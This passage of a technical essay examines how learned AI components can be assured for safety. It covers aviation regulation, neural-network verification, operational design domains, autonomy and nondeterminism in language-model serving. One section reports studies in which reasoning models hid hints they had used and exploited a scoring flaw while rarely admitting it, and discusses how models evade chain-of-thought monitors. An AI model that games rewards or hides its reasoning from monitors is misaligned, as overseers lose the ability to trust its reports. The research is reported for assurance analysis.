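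Later texts seem to keep a limit, though perhaps a looser one. In November 2025 the agency published a proposal for detailed rules, NPA 2025-07. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and says it bars them from learning in service. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone-regulation blog 120magl, says the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is right and complete, systems whose failure would be "hazardous", which the 2024 paper excluded, could now qualify. However, a blog is weak evidence for the wording of a regulation, and the proposal still has to become law.

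In June 2026 the agency proposed a third issue of the concept paper. EASA (2026) listed additions such as reinforcement learning and systems that act without a person present, but mentioned no change to the limit in the announcement. Its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators doesn't mention one either. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the industry standard that would supply some of the missing methods was still a draft in October, with publication due on 31 December.

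The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. It told Halldale that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses on aircraft. By that standard, opacity alone would exclude a system from such uses, even at level C, where assurance can rely more on testing and monitoring.

### Reliability without understanding

Some philosophers argue that people don't need to understand a system to rely on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the medical ethicist Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that careful evidence that these drugs helped patients justified their use, and that doctors should judge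 AI the same way.

A plausible explanation of how something works can also mislead, and measuring outcomes can reveal the mistake. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats because the irregular beats were a known warning sign and the drugs suppressed them. The reasoning seemed sound, but in a large trial, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo.

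But counting outcomes works only for harms common enough to show up. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none suffers a particular harm, the 3/*p* rule puts the rate of that harm below about one in 1,000. Rarer harms can go unnoticed for decades. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but investigators in the US did not link it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, until around 1980. John Vane's explanation of its main mechanism in 1971 had not revealed the risk either. London's argument therefore holds well for rates of harm down to about 10⁻³ and, with very large trials or good monitoring, perhaps 10⁻⁵. Below that, it depends on exposing many people first, which patients may accept from a medicine they need but airline passengers would not accept from an autopilot.

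Juan Durán and Nico Formanek make a more general argument in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper on computer simulations. Nobody can follow every step of a large climate or physics simulation, but they argue that people are justified in believing its results if the process that produced them is reliable. They give four grounds for judging that process reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

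For simulations this is persuasive, partly because simulations are less opaque than neural networks. Scientists chose the equations, and a programmer can say what each part of the code is for even if nobody can retrace a billion steps. Verification and expert judgement both draw on that knowledge. Much less of it is available for a learned model, so the case for trusting one rests mostly on robustness tests and the track record. Those are forms of testing and operating experience, so they have the same limit. They can support a failure rate down to about 10⁻⁶ for a system that answers quickly, and only a higher rate for a slow one. Durán and Formanek explain when scientists may believe a result, and they set no failure rate.

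Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that when a model fails to help people understand the thing it models, the cause is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the world, rather than opacity. Two equally opaque networks can differ in how much evidence supports that connection. A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs is supported by dermatology, since doctors already know that a lesion's appearance is related to disease. A network said to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces has no comparable scientific support, and may be picking up grooming or camera angles.

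This claim is about understanding phenomena, but it also applies to validation, where a readable classifier needs the same link to the world as an opaque one. For modest assurance claims, a missing link is therefore often a more urgent problem than opacity. For claims at the 10⁻⁹ level, the link is necessary but far from enough. Knowing that lesions are related to cancer gives an assessor no grounds for believing that the network is free of rare, dangerous errors.

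Wood and Rebera argue that people with good judgement and training can use opaque systems responsibly. In their example, security software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a guard checks the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The guard acts as the simple check around the opaque component. To use invented figures, if the software makes such a mistake once in 100 alerts and the guard misses one mistake in ten, one alert in 1,000 goes wrong, assuming that the guard's lapses are independent of the software's. Wood and Rebera stress that the human qualities involved can't be quantified, and that people may fail to intervene because they are in a hurry or trust the machine too much. Both points make it difficult to support a claim of an error rate much lower than one in 1,000.

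### Do explanations count as evidence?

EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system and distinguishes the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that help a pilot. An explanation supports an assurance claim only if it would have been different had the claim been false, and several popular kinds of explanation do badly on that test.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced maps that looked much the same as before. Such maps mostly show the edges in the image, so an assessor would learn almost nothing about the network from a sensible-looking one. Other methods passed, so the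 result is a reason to test each method rather than reject them all.

Language models can now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints at the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained models in six settings where a flaw let the models score points by cheating. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

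Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of the weight of evidence, applied to these figures, gives a rough estimate of how strongly a model's failure to mention a hint supports the claim that it didn't use the hint. A model that didn't use the hint will almost certainly not mention it. But the probability that Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't mention a hint it did use is still 0.75, so the evidence has a weight of about 0.14 on a scale where 1 is conclusive. For the cheating models, the weight is about 0.01. An admission is much stronger evidence that a model did use the hint, because a model that hadn't used it would rarely mention it as a reason.

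The gaps are smaller in more ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. These rates cover only one kind of inconsistency, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

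Written reasoning is also more informative when the model needs it to do the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, made the forbidden task hard enough that models had to work through it in writing, and the models then needed substantial help to hide what they were doing. Monitoring written reasoning can therefore help guard against complicated misbehaviour, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts that a model can take without reasoning in writing.

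Interpretability researchers study the network itself, and recent results suggest that its neurons mix concepts less than many had thought. If a single neuron mixed unrelated concepts, as the standard view held, engineers would have nothing to label. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic's researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

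If these findings hold for other models, they weaken the premise that nobody can follow a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that linking concepts to groups of neurons was still some way from the understanding that assurance needs, and labelled neurons would bring that understanding closer. A reviewer could look for a neuron that responds to something irrelevant, such as a hospital's logo on a scan, and check what happens when it is switched off. This would be a form of design analysis, and it could already strengthen a modest claim.

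Labelling neurons would not yet restore traceability or coverage. Labels attached after training describe what individual neurons seem to do, and someone would still have to show how thousands of labelled neurons together meet a requirement for what the system must do. A neuron with a "main" job may also have minor ones. In a model with a million neurons, the 10% that Cammarata's estimate leaves out would be 100,000, and an assessor trying to show that the model contains nothing unintended would have to account for all of them.

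## Missing specifications, open conditions and autonomy

An assessor can sometimes prove properties of a neural network without understanding how it works. The proof needs a requirement written as a formula, and for many learned systems nobody knows how to write one. People can write one for aircraft collision avoidance because the inputs are a few numbers with plain physical meanings.

### Five numbers and ten requirements

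ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Christensen and colleagues could guarantee their compressed ACAS X tables only at grid points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had already presented a way to cover the points in between.

The prototype they studied has 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 MB and were meant to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Its five inputs are:

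- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, in feet
- θ, the direction in which the other aircraft lies, relative to one's own heading
- ψ, the other aircraft's heading, relative to one's own
- *v*ₒ, one's own speed, in feet per second
- *v*ᵢ, the other aircraft's speed

The network computes five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one for each of four turns (weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right). The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

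Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for these networks. The third concerns an aircraft straight ahead that is flying towards one's own. If

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, *v*ₒ ≥ 980 and *v*ᵢ ≥ 960,

then "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. (The angles are in radians, so the other aircraft is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead.) Nobody has to define "aircraft" to state this, because the sensors have already reduced the other aircraft to a distance, two angles and a speed.

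### How Reluplex checks them

Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If no such input exists, the requirement holds. Each hidden unit is either on or off (with an output of zero), as in the 41-number battery alarm. Fixing which units are on reduces the network to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard procedure, can then determine whether they have a solution within the stated limits.

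A network with two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it computes

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*),

and the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Assume that some *x* breaks it, so that *y* > 1. If *x* is zero or more, only the first unit can be on, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, only the second unit is on, and *y* = *x* again, which is below zero. Both cases contradict the assumption, so two short arguments have covered infinitely many inputs.

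The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden units each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It starts by allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing that unit five times. Each step also narrows the range of values that other units can take. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the units, these ranges determined whether each of the others was on or off.

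| Requirement, shortened | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3 and 4. Aircraft straight ahead: the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
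| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Particular advice in a particular region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample |

The counterexample to requirement 8 was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the remedy was to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to requirement 2 instead showed that the requirement was wrong. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the other aircraft is already far away, and engineers decided that this was acceptable. Attempting a proof can therefore help with validation too, because people have to state exactly what they want, and the counterexamples show them where the stated requirement differs from it.

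The proved requirements are still far from a guarantee against collisions. In requirement 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they have less than a second before they could collide. Ruling out "clear of conflict" at that point doesn't show that the earlier advice was good. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with other work to check whether following the advice prevents collisions.

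### What verifiers can handle now

Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove requirement 1 for 41 networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that current tools are much faster. The competition's ACAS Xu test has 186 questions, including requirements 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and allows 116 seconds for each question. Three tools answered every question, each producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

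Judging by the order in which the results appear, requirement 1 holds for all 45 networks, and one tool proved it for each in under three seconds. Requirement 7 is false, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample in less than half a second. Requirement 2 appears to hold for two of the 36 networks that Reluplex checked. Reluplex reported that it held for only one, so it probably got one network wrong. Katz and colleagues had warned that Reluplex rounded its arithmetic and could not guarantee a correct answer.

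Verifiers still make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The runner-up gave none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. On a set of 200 questions about small image classifiers, a low-ranked tool reported 200 proofs and the winner only 123. The makers of that set had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, and an assessor would want the same, since assurance has to be open to inspection. Many verifiers also reason about exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

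The size of a network is no longer the main limit:

| Network | Weights | What the tools tried to prove | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The right kind of advice across whole regions of inputs | All 186 settled |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | The prediction stays in an expected range, or moves the right way when readings shift | All 62 settled, 17 by counterexample |
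| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one picture do not change its label | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 proved by the winner |

Engineers who know how parts wear out can write requirements for a model that predicts a part's remaining life. The requirements for image classifiers such as VGG-16 cover only images close to one already chosen. VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, but the claims about it are much weaker.

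### Pedestrians have no formula

If the network's input is a camera image instead of the five numbers, a proof that it detects every pedestrian would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian. Nobody can define that set in terms of pixel values.

The people who want the requirement understand it clearly but can't write it down. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) call the difference between the intended and specified functions the "semantic gap". They attribute it to complex and unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system and its interactions with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

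Verifiers prove a substitute property, usually local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same label to every *x*′ that differs from *x* by at most δ in each coordinate. For the vision transformers, δ is 1/255, or one step of brightness per pixel. A proof rules out one known kind of fault, in which a change too small to notice alters the label.

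A proof of local robustness doesn't show that the network recognises pedestrians. A detector that output "no pedestrian" for every image would be perfectly robust by this definition. Some benchmarks exclude that detector by requiring the correct label instead of merely the same one, but then a person has to label each picture, and the proof covers only images very close to it. An image of the same pedestrian in a different coat is many brightness steps away, so the proof doesn't cover it. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version that covers all inputs at once, but they could prove it only for small networks, and it would still concern consistency rather than correctness.

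The lack of a formula for what counts as a pedestrian is less of an obstacle to testing than to proof. People nearly always agree on whether a picture shows a pedestrian, so they can mark test results even though they can't define the rule they are using. With a representative sample, a developer can support a claim that the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. The missing definition matters for claims that testing can't come close to supporting, because proof would otherwise be the natural method.

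### What an operational design domain does

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the declared set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a car, it might specify road types, speeds, weather and hours of daylight. It limits the places and conditions in which the car has to detect a pedestrian, though it doesn't define what a pedestrian is. With those limits, testers know what to sample, data collectors know what to record, and the operator knows when the assurance claim no longer applies.

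Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) work through a hypothetical case in *What's Really Different with AI?*. The operational design domain (ODD) consists of straight inner-city roads with one lane in each direction, parking lanes alongside, pedestrians, and stationary vehicles of various types. A self-driving car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The danger is that the car stays in its lane and is going too fast to stop in time.

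Nolte and colleagues trace the fault to the specification, which omitted hidden areas that might contain people. To fix it, the developers add hidden areas to the car's model of the world and require the car to respond to pedestrians it can't yet see. If the car uses machine learning, the training data must also contain labelled hidden areas.

Part of the new requirement can even be a formula. Let *d* be the distance to the nearest place from which someone could step out, *t* the car's reaction time, *a* its braking deceleration and *v* its speed. The car can stop in time if

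*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

If a car has 12 metres in which to stop, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared (all invented figures), the limit is about 36 kilometres an hour. The formula has no term for pedestrians. It depends on where the car can't see, which engineers can work out largely from the distances its sensors measure, and they could prove that ordinary code enforces the limit. A good description of the conditions can therefore move part of a safety claim out of the component that nobody can specify and into code that engineers can specify.

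An ODD can be incomplete, as this one was when it left out hidden areas at first. Nobody can list everything that happens on a city street, so Nolte and colleagues also call for monitoring vehicles in service. If experience shows that developers underestimated a risk, they should be able to correct the system and, in severe cases, take the whole fleet off the road until the problem is fixed.

### Which difficulties are specific to learned systems

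Leaving out the hidden areas would have been just as dangerous in a car with hand-written software. This is the central argument of Nolte and colleagues, who work in academia and the vehicle, rail and chip industries. They think research, standards and regulation separate AI problems too sharply from other problems, and that many difficulties blamed on AI come from the open environment in which a vehicle has to work.

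Burton and Herd help to separate the two by dividing uncertainty into uncertainty in the environment, in the observations and in the technical system. In the parked-car example, nobody knows whether the pedestrian will step out (environment), a van blocks part of the camera's view (observations), and the software may misinterpret the images (system). Changing how engineers write the software affects only the uncertainty in the technical system.

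The table applies the distinction to the difficulties that Nolte and colleagues discuss:

| Difficulty | Would hand-written software face it? |
|---|---|
| Developers can't foresee every situation | Yes |
| Sensors have noise, limited resolution and blind spots | Yes |
| Someone must define safe behaviour on the road and find ways to measure it | Yes |
| Someone must turn safety targets for the vehicle into pass-or-fail tests | Yes |
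| Assumptions may prove wrong in service | Yes |
| People can't comprehend how the component reaches its output | Much less, so they count it as specific to learned systems |
| A slight change in the input can change the output sharply | They count it as specific to learned systems |
| The training data need the right labels, balance and coverage | No |
| Someone must connect a network's accuracy scores to the safety of the vehicle | Partly, since measures of vehicle safety are unsettled for all designs |

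(They call the first of the learned-system difficulties the "black box" character of AI models, but they mean opacity.)

The entry on slight changes is open to doubt, because the output of hand-written software can also change abruptly. The ten-line battery rule, for example, switches from silence to an alarm when the estimate falls to 12 minutes. But a reviewer can see where that switch happens and ask whether it belongs there. Much of the difficulty with slight changes may therefore come from opacity.

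Philip Koopman has remarked that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", referring to a common picture of safety engineering in which each level of requirements on the way down the V has matching tests on the way up. Nolte and colleagues reply that open environments also undermine the V, because the requirements at the top are already incomplete. They therefore recommend first analysing hazards in terms of the vehicle's behaviour, without assuming any particular technology, and then deriving the requirements for learned components from that analysis.

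Replacing the network with hand-written code is a fair test of Nolte and colleagues' argument. This would not help with the hidden pedestrian. It would help with detecting visible pedestrians, because engineers could read the code and look for functions that nobody asked for, but they still couldn't prove that it finds every pedestrian. The code would probably also find fewer of them, because otherwise developers would not have turned to machine learning. So the argument holds for validation and proof but is weaker for analysis of the design. It comes from a position paper that uses one invented case and doesn't measure how many real failures come from each source. Nolte and colleagues limit the argument to vehicles and to systems that developers train before release.

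### A model without a list of uses

Unlike the pedestrian detector, a general-purpose language model has no specific intended function. Hazard analysis normally starts from one. An infusion pump is meant to deliver a drug at a set rate, so engineers can ask what happens if it delivers too much, too little, too late or not at all. A model that drafts contracts, explains blood tests and writes code is meant, roughly, to respond well to text, and asking what happens if it responds badly doesn't produce a list of hazards. The harm depends on what the user is doing, so a wrong date that is a nuisance in a party invitation could be fatal in a dosing schedule.

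A missing specification makes testing harder as well as proof. Two people who would readily agree on whether something is a pedestrian may disagree about whether a summary is fair or whether advice to a worried patient is too blunt. Without a list of uses, testers also have no agreed usage profile to sample from, and the profile changes whenever users find something new to do with the model. Burton and Herd use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between decisions under risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and decisions under uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes. They see the job of safety assurance as moving decisions from uncertainty to risk when certainty isn't possible. For a general-purpose model, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

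An ODD would help, but it is hard to define for a chatbot. The limits of a car's ODD are mostly physical, and a map, a clock or a rain sensor can often show whether the car is within them. A chatbot's limits would have to be topics. Suppose a hotel deploys a chatbot only to handle bookings, and a guest writes, "I have chest pains, can I check out late?" The message is about a booking, but the best answer would address the chest pains. A developer could add a rule about medical emergencies, but it would not cover a guest who mentions a smell of gas.

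One benchmark in the verification competition illustrates what proof can do here. Its developers took sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, generated rephrasings of each, and used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each group of rephrasings and asked whether a small classifier gave the required answer everywhere inside it. The best tools settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The classifiers therefore failed somewhere in most boxes, though a point inside a box may not correspond to any real sentence. A successful proof doesn't cover rephrasings outside the box, and it doesn't verify the language model that produced the numbers.

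Developers can often specify what a model may do more easily than what it should say. If a model helps to run a company's accounts, "no payment above £100 without a manager's approval" is a precise requirement, and conventional code between the model and the bank can enforce it. Engineers can analyse that code or prove it correct without listing the model's uses. The resulting claim covers only payments above £100, and the model may still give the manager a misleading reason to approve one.

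### Autonomy raises the standard

Autonomy, which people often cite as a reason AI is hard to assure, is a different kind of obstacle from missing specifications and open conditions. A driverless shuttle on a closed track is highly autonomous but can have a short specification. A chatbot that drafts letters for a person to check and sign has very little autonomy, but nobody can list everything people will ask it to write.

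Autonomy takes away the person who would have caught an error. Let *H* be the highest acceptable rate of harm per use, and *c* the share of the system's errors that a person catches in time. If every uncaught error does harm, the system's own error rate may be as high as

*H* / (1 − *c*).

If the acceptable rate of uncaught errors is one in 100,000 uses and a supervisor catches nine errors in ten, the system itself may make one error in 10,000 uses. About 30,000 tests without a failure can establish that rate. Without the supervisor, the system may make only one error in 100,000 uses, which takes about 300,000 such tests to establish. The developer then needs ten times as much evidence, but of the same kind, and the engineers can see as much of the design as before.

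Conventional autonomous systems confirm this. Engineers have assured the pump's battery alarm, which goes off without anyone's permission, and reactor shutdown systems, which act without waiting for an operator. They could do so because the tasks are narrow and someone can write down when the system should act. Removing the supervisor can even simplify the argument, because nobody then has to justify a figure for *c*, and that figure would be hard to justify if the supervisor were someone like Wood and Rebera's security guard.

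The larger difficulty with autonomy is usually in specifying the required behaviour. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down in case a child follows, so engineers don't have to write that rule until the driver is removed. Burton and Herd count the transfer of decisions among the causes of the semantic gap because the system lacks the person's understanding of the situation. A supervised car can also leave roadworks, floods and a police officer's hand signals to its driver, but a driverless one needs a required behaviour for each, or at least a safe way to stop, and stopping on a level crossing isn't safe. Nolte and colleagues mention bad encounters with emergency services as a kind of harm that a definition of safety limited to physical injury can miss.

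An autonomous system also causes some of the situations it has to handle. For example, if a self-driving car brakes late at one junction, it arrives at the next with a van close behind it. Recordings from cars with human drivers contain few such situations, so developers also have to test the system while it is in control, in simulation or on the road.

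## Nondeterminism

A system is nondeterministic if the same recorded input can produce different outputs. People use the word for several different things, most of which engineers can remove if they accept some drawbacks. People still often cite nondeterminism as a reason that nobody can assure AI, because engineers usually expect a repeated test to give the same result.

### Four meanings

People call a system nondeterministic when:

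- Its software chooses at random on purpose. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.
- Its arithmetic varies slightly from run to run, which can change the output even at temperature 0.
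- Its output depends on something that nobody recorded.
- It learns in service, or its behaviour surprises people. Neither requires any chance. A chess program can surprise a grandmaster and still choose the same move in the same position every time.

Even deliberate random choices can be repeatable, because software generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for software that runs language models, shows how to get repeatable answers at a temperature of 0.7 by fixing the seed.

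The date is an example of unrecorded state. Some services insert it into hidden instructions that the model reads before the user's message. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) changed only this date and tested nine models on tasks where it should make no difference. Accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on maths problems between the best and worst dates of 2024. Two ordinary days would differ much less. For one small model, the standard deviation across dates was under 1% of its average score. The researchers also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 twice on each of seven days. Its scores changed from day to day, but the two runs on any one day always scored the same, so the apparent randomness came from the unlogged date.

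### The FAA's conflicting statements

The FAA has described AI algorithms as both nondeterministic and deterministic. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, an undated document with no references later than 2021, blames the "evolving, non-deterministic nature of these algorithms" for the difficulty of certifying AI in air traffic management. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, told an advisory committee that "Learned AI creates deterministic algorithms". (Pham is the agency's chief technical adviser on AI.)

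In its research plan, the FAA confuses learning with randomness. It objects that current practice requires "repeatable and deterministic results", which many AI technologies don't give. One of the two works it cites for this is a 2016 report on verifying adaptive systems, which keep changing in use. But the plan later assumes that developers will have "locked" the algorithm before deployment, so that it no longer learns. It gives no separate reason to think that a locked algorithm's outputs vary.

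The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which concerns aircraft software, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which changes. It describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms", and Pham's slide shortens this description. But five pages later, in a passage about learned AI, the FAA wants testing tools that suit "the stochastic nature of AI". The roadmap is therefore inconsistent, and it also conflicts with the plan.

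One possible explanation is that training involves chance even if the finished product does not. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) draws this distinction for lawyers. In its example, a developer who trains a credit-scoring model several times gets models that may give the same applicant different scores, but each model gives that applicant the same score every time. An assessor normally judges one trained model, so randomness in training matters mainly when the developer trains a replacement. But if the FAA meant this, it is odd to ask for it in tools that test the finished product.

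Pham's statement describes well a small network on a flight computer that handles one input at a time and always does its sums in the same order. It is too broad for AI in general, because being fixed and being deterministic are separate properties. A chatbot with fixed weights can give a different answer each time it samples. A system that learns can also be repeatable. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that two separate training runs of the same model using SGLang, another program for running language models, produced identical results throughout.

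### How server load changes an answer

Most commercial services can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the reply should always be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, attributes this mainly to rounding that depends on how busy the server is.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. The exact total is 1012. If it adds them in pairs, it gets

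(1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010,

because 1004 rounds to 1000 and 1008 rounds to 1010. If it adds them one at a time, each 4 disappears in the rounding and the total stays at 1000.

A server running a language model handles many users' requests together in a batch, on a graphics processor with many cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes how the size of the batch changes the order in which the processor adds numbers. With few requests, the processor splits each long sum between cores to keep them all busy, then combines the parts. With many requests, each core can add up a whole sum from start to finish. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though none of their text enters it.

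Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculations in a language model's reply almost never depend on which processor core finishes first, and that a processor can repeat the same large multiplication a thousand times and get the same result. Many engineers had attributed nondeterminism to cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Given the same set of requests from all its users, the server would give the same answers. It is therefore deterministic if "input" means everything the server receives, but not if it means only what one user typed.

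To measure the effect, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in giving Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When He changed the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions matched.

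A rounding difference usually changes nothing, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks. Later tokens then diverge too, because each depends on the ones before it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from a busy server with replies the same model had produced one at a time. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and few matched after it.

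A model's different answers to the same question can all be correct. If asked where Feynman was born, it might answer "Queens" or "New York City", and both are right because Queens is in New York City. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that variation inside a model may not matter to business software if every result is equivalent for the process that uses it. Variation matters to an assurance claim only if some outputs are acceptable and others are failures.

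### What repeatability costs

Adding numbers in a fixed order prevents the processor from using the fastest method for each batch. In a speed test by He, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown in SGLang to about 34%, but still recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

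Making one request repeatable may slow down everyone who shares the server. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and only one had to be repeatable, SGLang's throughput fell by 56%. Their own system generates text the fast way, then recomputes the answers that must be repeatable, using fixed-size blocks, and backs up if a token differs. The amount of extra computation therefore depends on how many users need repeatable answers. Zhao and colleagues instead pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries, which lets them keep most of the fast kernels. Their system had 15% to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's repeatable mode, but it does badly when only a few people are using the server.

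Some of the modes meant to make a model's output repeatable don't fully do so. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens stayed identical, down to the last bit, under different server conditions. On one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, most of the vLLM and SGLang configurations meant to be repeatable passed every comparison, but one SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons of one type. On another, Gemma 3 4B, every configuration had mismatches in every type of test. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, but it breaks the guarantee of repeatability. vLLM still labels its mode as beta.

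Qin and colleagues then built their own system and proved that it is repeatable, assuming that the compiler and a few other components work correctly. They could attempt a proof because this requirement, unlike "detects every pedestrian", can be stated exactly as producing the same bits from the same prompt and the same starting point for the random draws. The system also passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. It is faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than SGLang's, and slower than either program's normal mode. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a system can meet their definition and still give wrong answers.

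### Why chance barely affects the failure rate

Suppose a system fails on input *x* with probability *q*(*x*), and that *x* comes up in use with probability π(*x*). The chance that a randomly chosen use ends in failure is

*p* = Σ π(*x*) *q*(*x*),

the average of *q* over the operational profile. If the system is deterministic, *q* is always 0 or 1. If it isn't, *q* can lie anywhere between them. The average is all that matters for the failure rate, as two imaginary systems show:

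| | Deterministic system | Random system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on each input | 1 for one input in 1,000, and 0 for the rest | 0.001 for every input |
| Failure rate in use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of passing 2,995 randomly chosen tests | 5% | 5% |
| What happens if a user retries after a failure | It fails again | It almost certainly works |
| What a tester learns by repeating a test | Nothing | As much as from a new input |

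The 3/*p* rule therefore applies unchanged to both systems. An assessor who draws a fresh input for every test does not need to know which system is being tested.

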